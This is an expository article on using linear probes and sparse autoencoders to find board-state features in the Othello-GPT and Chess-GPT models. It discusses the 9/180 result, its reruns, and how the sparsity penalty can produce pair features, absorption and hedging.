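# Finding board-state features in Othello and chess models with sparse autoencoders

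## Othello and chess models, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT are small language models trained on game records. Each learns to continue a list of moves, and in the process develops a fairly exact internal record of which piece is on which square. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, use the two models to test sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into a large set of simpler parts, called features, without human labels. The method is hard to evaluate on a model of English because nobody has a list of the features the model should contain. For a board game, a short program can compute the true position after every move, so researchers can check the features against it.

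### Othello and the two transcript models

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. Each move places a disc on an empty square and must trap at least one straight line of enemy discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. For example, if Black has a disc on c4, White has discs on d4 and e4, and f4 is empty, Black can play f4 and turn d4 and e4 black. A player who cannot trap anything passes. The game ends when neither side can move, after at most 60 placements, and the side with more discs wins.

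Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves. The colour of the disc is much harder to work out. A disc from move 5 may have flipped several times by move 40, and each flip depended on what was on other squares then.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built Othello-GPT to test whether a network would track the state of the board without being trained to. It is a transformer, the design behind current language models, with 8 layers and an internal width of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is only the sequence of moves, without the board, the rules or the disc colours. After training, its top-ranked move is illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising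 games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of the game tree, a model trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Checking only the model's first choice is a lenient test, though. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but rises with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

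*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) introduces Chess-GPT, a model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written in standard notation (e.g. "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). The model predicts this text one character at a time, so it has to learn that "N", "f" and "3" form a single move. Like Othello-GPT, it does not receive the board as input. Karvonen trained a 16-layer version, which makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, and an 8-layer version, which does so 99.6% of the time and has the same depth and width as Othello-GPT. Unlike the random Othello games, the chess games were played by people trying to win, so predicting them well requires more than knowing which moves are legal.

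### Activations and linear probes

Inside a transformer, every position in the input has its own running vector, the residual stream. In both game models (with the exception of nothing but their depth) it holds 512 numbers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, in two steps:

$$x^{\text{mid}}_l = x_l + \sum_h \text{Att}_{l,h}(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}}_l + \text{MLP}_l(x^{\text{mid}}_l)$$

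The attention heads, $\text{Att}_{l,h}$, bring in information from earlier moves. The MLP, a small neural network, then transforms the information gathered at the current position. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, such as the 512 numbers after layer 6 at move 20. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can trace any weighted sum of its entries back to the layers and heads that contributed to it.

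A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a chosen fact from an activation. For one Othello square with three possible states it computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ holds 512 weights for each state and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. The researcher supplies activations with the correct answers and fits $W$ to them. A probe this simple can do little computing of its own. If it succeeds on new games, the network must already have put the fact into a readily accessible form, as a direction in the space of activations.

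Li and colleagues first tried linear probes with the labels black, white and empty. The error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for probes on an untrained network. Adding one nonlinear layer to the probes reduced the error rate to as low as 1.7%. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) soon overturned this conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, using the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, so black discs are "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. With these labels, a linear probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly.

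| Model | Labels for each square | Probe | Best accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | black, white, empty | linear | 75.0% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Othello-GPT | black, white, empty | nonlinear | 98.7% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Othello-GPT | mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Chess-GPT, 8 layers | 12 kinds of piece, or blank | linear | 99.1% | Karvonen |
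| Chess-GPT, 16 layers | 12 kinds of piece, or blank | linear | 99.6% | Karvonen |

The labels matter so much because a linear probe can only form weighted sums, and converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white requires a product. If a disc counts as +1 when it is mine and −1 when it is yours, and the turn counts as +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then multiplying the two numbers gives the disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of the two numbers equals their product, but one nonlinear layer can compute it. Both kinds of probe therefore used the same information, and the nonlinear one converted it into the colour labels that Li and colleagues had chosen. For chess, Karvonen used the relative encoding from the start and fitted separate probes for White's moves and Black's.

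Raw accuracy can still overstate what a probe has found, because some of the board is easy to guess. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured this with a classifier that doesn't use Othello-GPT. Its input is a summary of the moves that records who placed a disc where and when, but ignores all flips, and it gets about 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe scores lower, at 74.5% in Garg's rerun, so it gives no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear mine/yours probe reaches 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the no-flip classifier and perfect accuracy. This is good evidence that the network tracks the board, and it makes the mine/yours probe the natural standard for any unsupervised method.

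Probing is correlational, so a probe might find information that the network never uses. Nanda and colleagues therefore added a probe's direction to the residual stream to change a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the edit. Karvonen similarly erased pieces from Chess-GPT's activations. In the larger model, this raised the share of moves that were legal on the altered board from about 41% to 92%, a clear effect but less clean than in Othello. Board representations don't seem to be limited to these networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they also learn the board layout.

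The main reason to want something other than probes is that a probe can find only what its labels describe, so a researcher has to guess what the activations might represent before testing for it. Switching from black/white to mine/yours labels made what had looked like a complicated nonlinear code for the board look simple, though the activations were the same. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model. They also found a direction for discs flipped on the current move, which isn't strictly needed to describe the board, because they thought to test for it. Karvonen likewise found that Chess-GPT's activations distinguish weak players from strong ones by fitting a probe to the players' ratings.

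Cao and colleagues also cite a caveat about the models themselves, from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It concerns a second version of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. This model accepts a continuation after one opening and rejects it after another that reaches the identical position, even though the same continuations are legal from both. Vafa and colleagues sampled boards with two such histories each and counted how often a model treated both histories alike. The championship model scored 0.00, and the version trained on random games scored 0.98. When they replaced 10% of a model's moves with other legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, and the random-game model completed 97%.

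Most dictionary-learning work on Othello uses the random-game model, so the finding does not undermine it directly. It does affect how far legal play can be trusted as evidence that a model tracks the board, since both versions almost always make legal moves when nobody interferes. Chess-GPT was also trained on human games, but on about 120 times as many as the human-game Othello model. Karvonen suspects that the small size of the Othello set limited that model's performance. Vafa and colleagues did not test a chess model.

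### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder needs only a model's activations, not labels, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The version that most later work treats as standard comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted units that were easier to interpret than single neurons, which rarely respond to only one kind of input. One neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

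In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) applied the same design to the two game models. They trained autoencoders on activations $x$ from the residual stream after the sixth layer. The autoencoders had 4,096 or 8,192 features, which is 8 or 16 times the width of the activation.

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns an activation into feature values:

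$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$, computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each feature, and adds a threshold term $b_e$. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Each row of $W_e$ works rather like a linear probe, except that nobody chose in advance what it should detect.

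The decoder goes the other way and rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$, a column of $W_d$, is the direction for feature $i$, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. If three features are active with values 2, 0.5 and 1, the reconstruction is the offset plus twice the first direction, half the second and once the third.

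Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error (Bricken and colleagues use the squared error). The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Switching on a feature therefore lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. The directions $d_i$ all have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every feature value and doubling the length of every direction. The L1 penalty is known to also push down the values of features that should be on, and designs such as gated and TopK autoencoders exist partly to avoid this.

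The autoencoder describes 512 numbers with 4,096 because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more facts than it has dimensions by giving each fact a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, an activation of only two numbers is a point in a plane, and it could store three facts as arrows of equal length at 120 degrees to one another. A dictionary of two arrows couldn't list all three facts. A dictionary of three could, but equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out, so they can be added to any description without moving the point. Every point therefore has infinitely many descriptions. Only one of these leaves at least one arrow unused, and it also has the smallest L1 penalty. If few facts hold at a time, this sparse description is the right one, so a wide dictionary needs sparsity to be usable.

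It is less obvious how much of this applies to board games. Chess has 768 possible piece-on-square facts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), which is more than the model's 512 dimensions. Othello has only 128 disc-on-square facts, which would fit without overlap, although the network may well store other things too.

Two numbers usually describe a trained autoencoder. L0 is the average number of features active on one input, and a lower value means a sparser description. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. It is

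$$\frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost. Neither number says whether a feature means anything. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, make the point in general terms: the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and the recovery of a known structure is a separate matter that needs its own test. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single number that would tell them whether their autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory.

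### Checking a feature against the board

In board games, researchers can check a model's features against known answers. Karvonen and colleagues define a board-state property as a function that takes a position and returns 1 or 0, such as "there is a knight on f3" or "a bishop is pinned". A program replays the moves and computes the answer for every position in thousands of games, without human judgement or errors. Nobody can write such a program for most of what a language model might represent, such as sarcasm or the topic of a paragraph, so researchers studying language models read examples and form an opinion.

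People still choose which properties go on the list, so their preconceptions can return. A feature that matches nothing on the list may be meaningless, or it may track something nobody thought to include. The model also encodes pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than by color, so a program that checks for white knights would mark a feature for "my knight on f3" as wrong half the time. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by using only activations from just before White's moves, when "mine" means "white".

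Scoring a feature means treating it as a yes-or-no detector. Suppose that "my knight is on f3" holds in 100 of 1,000 positions, and that some feature is active in 50 positions, 45 of which really have the knight. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that are correct, 45 out of 50, or 0.90. Recall is the share of true cases that it catches, 45 out of 100, or 0.45. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

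$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.45}{0.90 + 0.45} = 0.60$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a feature needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a feature that never fired would be right in 900 of the 1,000 positions, compared with 940 for this one.

Precision, recall and F1 depend on the threshold above which a feature counts as active, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen position with the knight has a higher feature value than a randomly chosen position without it, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If the feature in the example has only two values, on and off, its AUROC is 0.72.

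AUROC does not depend on how rare a property is, and many board-game properties are rare. Suppose a property holds in 10 of 1,000 positions, and a feature fires on all 10 but also on 5% of the others. The feature has a high AUROC of 0.975, but its precision is only about 0.17, because roughly five of every six firings are false alarms. Studies that use different measures can therefore give quite different impressions of the same dictionary.

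## First tests: does any single feature report the state of a square?

The simplest way to check a dictionary against the board is to look, square by square, for a feature that indicates whether the square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds an enemy disc. Linear probes can read nearly all of this from Othello-GPT. If the network represents each of these facts with its own direction, and a sparse autoencoder recovers those directions, then most squares should have matching features. The first such test found very few.

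### An early look without the true board

In *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, a student project at MIT, Girit and Rezaei (2023) trained dictionaries on the random-game model of Li and colleagues. Girit and Rezaei expected the method to have trouble because many of the features that Bricken and colleagues had found in text respond to surface clues, such as Arabic script, whereas an Othello network has to combine information from many moves.

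The first evidence was reconstruction error. With 8,192 features, the mean squared error rose from 0.370 at the first layer to 0.744 at the fifth. Published dictionaries of the same relative size for Pythia-70m, a small English language model, had errors of 0.056 to 0.148 over the same layers. I wouldn't put much weight on that gap, because doubling every activation quadruples the squared error, and the two models' activations may not be similar in size.

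Girit and Rezaei then looked at the boards on which individual features were most active, without comparing the features with the contents of the squares. They could not interpret most of the features. They had guessed that some would mark the area of the last move, but few did. More were tied to the area of the next move. The clearest case was feature 15 in a dictionary of 4,096. In 90% of the positions where its value exceeded 0.001, the next move fell in a small cluster of squares around G4. These features seem more likely to reflect which moves are legal than which moves are good. Girit and Rezaei suggested that good strategy makes some moves easy to predict, but the model had learned from random legal moves, so there was no strategy to pick up.

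### Nine square states out of 180

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues made that comparison in *Research Report: Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT* (2024). The same five researchers had helped to establish the method the year before with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They wanted a test in which they named the features in advance, instead of training a dictionary and then looking for anything that made sense.

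They trained their own Othello-GPT with the same depth and width as the original, but on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. As a result, it was worse at predicting legal moves, with an error rate of 5% compared with 0.01% for Li and colleagues' model.

Next they fitted linear probes after layer 6, to find out which facts a dictionary could reasonably be expected to contain. The probes got 10% of squares wrong, much worse than probes on the original model but far better than chance. To turn a probe's three scores for a square into a detector for a single state, Huben and colleagues took that state's score $a$ and subtracted the average of the other two:

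$$s = a - \tfrac{1}{2}(b + c)$$

There were 192 detectors, one for each of the three possible states of the 64 squares. All of them had an AUROC above 0.9 except the 12 for the four central squares, which are filled from the start of the game. The other 180 square states became the targets for features, with an AUROC threshold of 0.9 that Huben and colleagues admitted was partly arbitrary.

Their autoencoder had 1,024 features, twice the width of the activations, and a simpler design than the one that later studies used:

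$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\top} f(x)$$

The encoder and decoder share the same matrix $W$ (tied weights), and the decoder has no offset. After training on 100,000 games, about 122 features were active on a typical input, and the reconstruction left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A count of 122 isn't very sparse, but even a perfect dictionary of square states would need 64 active features, one for each square.

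Only nine of the 180 targets had a feature that passed, and all nine features distinguished empty squares from filled ones. The best feature for disc colour was for a corner square, with an AUROC of 0.86. The best anywhere else reached 0.83.

The features that passed detect empty squares and corner discs, which are the easy cases. Whether a square is empty follows directly from the list of moves. A corner disc can never flip, because no line of discs extends past it on both sides, so its colour depends only on who placed it. For discs everywhere else, the network has to keep track of flips, and the dictionary had no good single-feature detectors for them.

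Huben and colleagues repeated the training ten times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, to see whether the nine were an accident. The successes kept falling on the ring of 12 squares around the centre and on the corners. In some runs, features for corner discs passed 0.9 at telling own discs from enemy discs, and they were the only colour detectors to do so. The inner ring may be favoured because its squares come into play at the start and affect which other moves are legal, but Huben and colleagues did not test this explanation.

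### What the other features responded to

If about a thousand features don't indicate the state of single squares, they may instead indicate which moves are legal, since Othello-GPT's task is to predict legal moves. Many features did score fairly well as detectors of legal moves.

The scores were misleading because a legal move always goes to an empty square. Suppose a square is empty in 50 of 100 positions, and moving there is legal in 20 of those 50. A feature that fires whenever the square is empty catches all 20 legal cases and stays off in 50 of the 80 positions where the move is illegal. This gives it an AUROC of 0.81 for legality, although it contains no information about whether the move would trap anything. When Huben and colleagues plotted the values of some apparent legal-move features, they found that the features were detecting empty squares.

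For each of the 192 probe directions, they also looked for the feature with the highest cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The nearest features were fairly close to the probes but did not match them. Cao and colleagues note that two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions have a similarity of only about 0.035 in absolute value. The best of 1,024 random directions would typically reach about 0.14. Huben and colleagues pointed out that a similarity of 0.6 can be enough for almost perfect classification, but features could lie near a probe direction and still classify badly.

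The values of one such feature fell into two clear groups, but the groups did not correspond to any single square being empty, own or enemy. On the boards where the feature was most active, the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. It was also partly active, with a value of 12, on boards where the five squares in the next column, E2 to E6, were all white.

That pattern is readable, but a list of single-square facts would not include it. The evidence for it is weaker than for the nine empty-square detectors because it comes from boards where the feature was strong. Those boards don't show how often F2 to F6 are all white while the feature is off. Huben and colleagues said they found Othello boards much harder to read by eye than English text, and they left the vast majority of features unexamined.

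### Objections and reruns

Huben, posting as Robert_AIZI, discussed the study with other researchers online. Much of the discussion was about whether a fairer test would have found more.

One concern was that the model, which made an illegal prediction 5% of the time, might not represent the board clearly. Huben agreed that clearer representations ought to be easier to find, but replied that the probes had found the square states in this same model, so missing them was still a failure of the dictionary. If dictionaries only work on networks trained almost to perfection, it's unclear whether they would work on large language models.

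Members of Neel Nanda's research group then reported that they had already trained dictionaries with various sizes and sparsity penalties on Li and colleagues' original model, also at layer 6, and had found "extremely similar results". They had not written up the work and gave no counts, but their report makes it unlikely that the weak model explains most of the gap.

Another objection was that the autoencoder needed more training. Four passes through the data had given a clearly better balance of sparsity and reconstruction than one pass, which suggests that it was still improving. A commenter recommended 10 or even 100 times as much data, and Huben listed more data as a next step. Huben had also not measured loss recovered, so it was unclear whether the 17% of the variance that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct included information about the board that the model needs.

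Geometry explains the complaint about tied weights. Suppose the network writes fact A along the direction (1, 0) and fact B along (0.6, 0.8). With tied weights, a feature that writes A must also read along (1, 0), so it has a value of 0.6 when only B is true. A threshold can hide this false signal, but it also lowers the feature's value when A is true. An encoder with its own weights could instead read along (0.8, −0.6), which gives 0.8 for A and 0 for B, while the decoder still writes A along (1, 0).

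Huben tried untied weights and saw a small improvement, mainly in layers 2 to 4. Moving to an earlier layer seems to have mattered more. In another rerun, layers 2 and 3 worked best, with up to 30 good detectors at layer 3. With both changes, the number of square states with a good detector rose from 9 to 33 out of 180, or 18%. Nearly all the layer-3 detectors were for squares next to the centre or on the edge of the board. The ring of 20 squares between them had only one detector.

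Earlier layers did better, which is odd because later layers contain no less information about the board. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the original model classify about 99.4% of squares correctly at each of the last three layers. The decline in single-square features therefore probably has more to do with how the network arranges the information than with how much it has. Another researcher, who was training dictionaries of 512 to 1,024 features on that model, described a similar trend in the discussion. Simple square features were more common in the middle layers, while later layers had more features for several neighbouring squares at once. This researcher's explanation was that by the end the network only needs to represent which moves are legal.

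### The same test at every layer

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested single features in all eight layers of an Othello-GPT they had trained. For each of ten random seeds, they took the 50 best features with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of some square, then counted how often each square appeared. Corner and edge squares appeared most often at layer 1, and central squares became more common at layers 2 and 4.

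These maps show where the better features are, but they don't replace the figure of 33, because the threshold here is much lower. A feature with almost no false alarms can pass while missing more than half of what it is supposed to detect. Du and colleagues concluded that dictionaries give more distinct and structured features than probes do, but they compared maps of different things. For the dictionaries they counted good detectors, and for the probes they counted neurons whose weights resembled the probe directions.

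They also looked for features that track disc stability, which earlier probing work on Othello had not examined. A disc is stable if it can't flip again for the rest of the game. Two of the highest-scoring features, both at layer 2, each reached an AUROC of 0.95 for stability at a different corner.

But every disc in a corner is stable, so at a corner the test can't separate "stable" from "filled", much as it couldn't separate legal moves from empty squares. The second feature's scores fall steadily along the edge leading away from its corner, from 0.95 to 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85. A feature that only tracked the corner would produce similar scores, because Du and colleagues' program counts an edge disc as stable if it is next to a stable disc, so stability on an edge usually starts from a filled corner.

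The program's rule is also slightly wrong because it ignores colour. It would label a black disc beside a white corner as stable even when White could trap it by playing on its other side. Du and colleagues noted that the features varied between seeds, and that what looked like stability might be a combination of simpler edge and corner features. Exact labels only help if the program computes the property the researcher has in mind and no simpler property would score almost as well.

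### How much a missing match can prove

A search for single features can establish that a one-to-one match exists. If one feature separates empty from filled on a given square in thousands of unseen positions, the dictionary contains a detector for whether that square is filled. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) report in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* that they found features of every type known from probing, though they don't give the proportion of squares covered. Their result is compatible with that of Huben and colleagues, since a dictionary can have some features of each type and still have none for most squares.

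A failed search proves much less. Suppose that a feature is either on or off and never fires wrongly. Its AUROC is then

$$\frac{1 + \text{recall}}{2}$$

so it has to catch 80% of the true cases to reach 0.9. If two such features each caught a different half of the positions in which a square holds an enemy disc, both would score 0.75 and fail. Together they would report the disc without a single error. The count of 33 would be the same whether the dictionary had lost the other square states or had divided each of them among several features.

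Cao and colleagues separate these possibilities by scoring dictionaries in two ways. One score uses the best single feature for each property, and the other combines all the reliable features to rebuild the whole board. Huben and colleagues used only the first kind of score.

Some commenters thought that single squares were the wrong thing to look for. They argued that researchers don't get to choose the concepts a network uses, and that the sparsity penalty may favour features for combinations of squares. Huben accepted much of this but drew a different lesson. The probes showed that the model contained a description of the board that people understand, and the dictionary had features that people could interpret, yet most of that description was missing from the individual features. Anyone hoping to use a dictionary to find a particular fact inside a more important model would face the same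 problem. Huben called the result a single demonstration that this can happen, and softened the wording of the original claims after criticism.

One commenter proposed training small probes on the values of a few features at a time, to see whether combinations of features could classify the squares that no single feature could. Huben replied that someone should definitely try it.

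## Why a sparse dictionary may store groups of squares

The sparsity penalty is smaller when a dictionary uses one feature for "A and B" instead of separate features for A and B, even if the model stores A and B separately. Huben and colleagues tested features one at a time and found detectors for 9, and later 33, of 180 square states. A dictionary trained under the sparsity penalty could do badly on such a test yet do well when researchers combine its features, as the commenter suggested. An online post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, makes the same argument about language models.

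### One feature for two squares

An example with just two squares, A and B, shows the effect. Suppose a network represents "my disc is on A" by a direction $a$ and "my disc is on B" by a direction $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation is the sum of whichever directions apply. Suppose also that the player to move has discs on both squares in 40% of positions, only on A in 20%, only on B in 20%, and on neither in 20%.

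The obvious dictionary contains $a$ and $b$. Another possible dictionary adds a third direction for the pair:

$$d_{AB} = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the direction length 1, so the pair feature needs a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to rebuild $a+b$.

| Position | Probability | Active features without the pair | L1 cost | Active features with the pair | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
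| A only | 0.2 | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| B only | 0.2 | B | 1 | B | 1 |
| Both | 0.4 | A and B | 2 | pair | 1.41 |
| Neither | 0.2 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Average | | 1.2 active | 1.2 | 0.8 active | 0.97 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them, and it is lower with the pair feature.

The autoencoder also needs an encoder that can produce these values with one linear step and a ReLU. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the amounts of $a$ and $b$ in the activation, each 0 or 1. Then this encoder works:

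$$f_A = \text{ReLU}(x_a - x_b), \quad f_B = \text{ReLU}(x_b - x_a), \quad f_{AB} = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(x_a + x_b - 1)\big)$$

When both discs are present, the first two features cancel to zero and the third is $\sqrt{2}$. When only A is present, the first feature is 1 and the others are zero.

Suppose a researcher looks for a detector of "my disc is on A", which is true in 60% of positions. The feature $f_A$ never fires wrongly, but it catches only a third of the true cases and has an F1 of 0.5. The best single feature is the pair feature $f_{AB}$, with a precision of 1, a recall of two thirds and an F1 of 0.8. Its AUROC is 0.83, so it would fail the threshold of 0.9 that Huben and colleagues used. But the rule "A is mine if either $f_A$ or $f_{AB}$ is active" has an F1 of 1.0, because the dictionary has kept all the information about square A and split it between the two features.

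Larger groups reduce the sparsity penalty more. For $n$ squares with directions at right angles, one group feature has the value $\sqrt{n}$, while the values of separate features add up to $n$. A feature for five discs in a column, like the one Huben and colleagues noticed for F2 to F6, would have a value of about 2.2, compared with a total of 5 for separate features.

Huben and colleagues' dictionary has 1,024 features, too few to give one to each of the more than 17,000 possible pairs of square states in Othello. The L1 saving from a pair feature is 0.59 times the share of positions in which the pair occurs, so common groups should get features first.

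Overlapping groups can also force a choice between some reconstruction error and a less sparse description. Suppose the dictionary has pair features for discs A and B and for discs A and C, but none for B and C. The single-disc feature for C should then be on when C is alone or with B, and off when C is with A. A ReLU unit adds up fixed contributions from its inputs, so if B makes no difference to this feature when A is absent, it makes none when A is present. When all three discs are present, the single-disc features for B and C therefore both stay off, and the two pair features can't rebuild the activation without counting A twice.

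It's also unclear how much of Huben and colleagues' result the argument explains, because their dictionary used almost twice as many active features per position as a square-by-square description needs. Some of those features may have carried information besides the board.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes an early test of this idea, in which autoencoders trained on artificial data with two hidden dimensions seemed to learn combinations of the true features. A commenter objected that the true features of the first dataset were not the ones the author had intended, and the author agreed. The example above assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the model's own units, but in a trained network that assumption needs evidence.

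### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers have described several related effects in language models. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides much of the evidence. It tested whether dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B had features for the first letter of a word. A program can check first letters exactly, just as it can check the squares of a board.

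In one dictionary, "starts with L" had split into two features, one for lowercase and one for capital letters. This feature splitting does little harm if researchers look for both features. Chanin and colleagues detected it by fitting a small probe to the best feature, then to the best two, and so on. They noted when an added feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. This is essentially the pooled test that the commenter proposed for Othello.

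Feature absorption is harder to notice. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a separate "short" feature fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" probe as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect if the S component was first removed from the feature's direction.

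They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one fact implies another. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and of length 1. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder reads along | Decoder writes along |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific feature | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

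If the word is "short", the activation is $f_1 + f_2$, the general feature has the value $1-\delta$ and the specific one has the value 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. In the proof, the second decoder direction can grow longer than 1. If all directions are rescaled to length 1, the penalty still falls from 2 to 1.41, the same reduction as in the two-square example.

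The two cases match because "A and B" implies A, just as "short" implies "starts with S". But the model stores something about "short", while the pair AB exists only in the dictionary. Absorption can also occur without spare features. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four features on data with four true features, and it absorbed one of them when one fact implied another. Othello has such implications, since a square that holds my disc is always filled. A feature for "filled" could therefore fail to activate whenever the disc is mine.

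A dictionary with too few features can also fail by mixing related facts in one feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single feature on data with two facts, one of which implied the other. The feature mostly followed the more general fact, but its direction also included about a quarter as much of the specific one. This mixing, called hedging, lowers the reconstruction error. When the two facts merely tended to occur together, an autoencoder with two features learned both correctly. This suggests that correlation between squares is not enough to produce pair features, and that the dictionary must also have room for them.

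| Effect | What happens | Main cause | In a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several narrow features replace a general one | Room for finer features | more common |
| Absorption | A general feature is off when a specific one is on | Sparsity penalty, with one fact implying another | worse |
| Hedging | One feature's direction mixes two facts | Reconstruction error, with too few features | milder |
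| Pair features | A feature fires only when two facts hold together | Sparsity penalty, with spare features | probably more common |

Adjusting the sparsity doesn't easily prevent this grouping. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that autoencoders with a fixed average number of active features mix correlated facts when that number is too low, and also mix facts when it is too high.

So far, the group features have rebuilt activations without error. A group feature can also save cost by leaving out detail. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, considered a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, whose directions share a common part $v$ of length 1 and each have a separate part of length $\alpha$. If $k$ members are active, a dictionary can use $k$ features and make no error, or one feature for $v$ and lose the separate parts, a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. With a penalty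 of $\lambda$ per active feature, the single feature is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty must exceed 0.5 with two active members but only 0.33 with four. A direct comparison of the two losses on artificial data put the switch within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. The autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues trained followed the prediction in only 12 of 16 settings. If neighbouring squares have overlapping directions in Othello-GPT, the same trade-off could favour one feature for an area of the board over several features for individual squares.

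### What each type of autoencoder can detect

An encoder's design also limits which features it can have. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit in terms of the set of activations that turn a feature on. For a standard ReLU autoencoder, and for the JumpReLU variant, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero, that set is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero, can separate concepts by angle, but they use the same number of features for every input.

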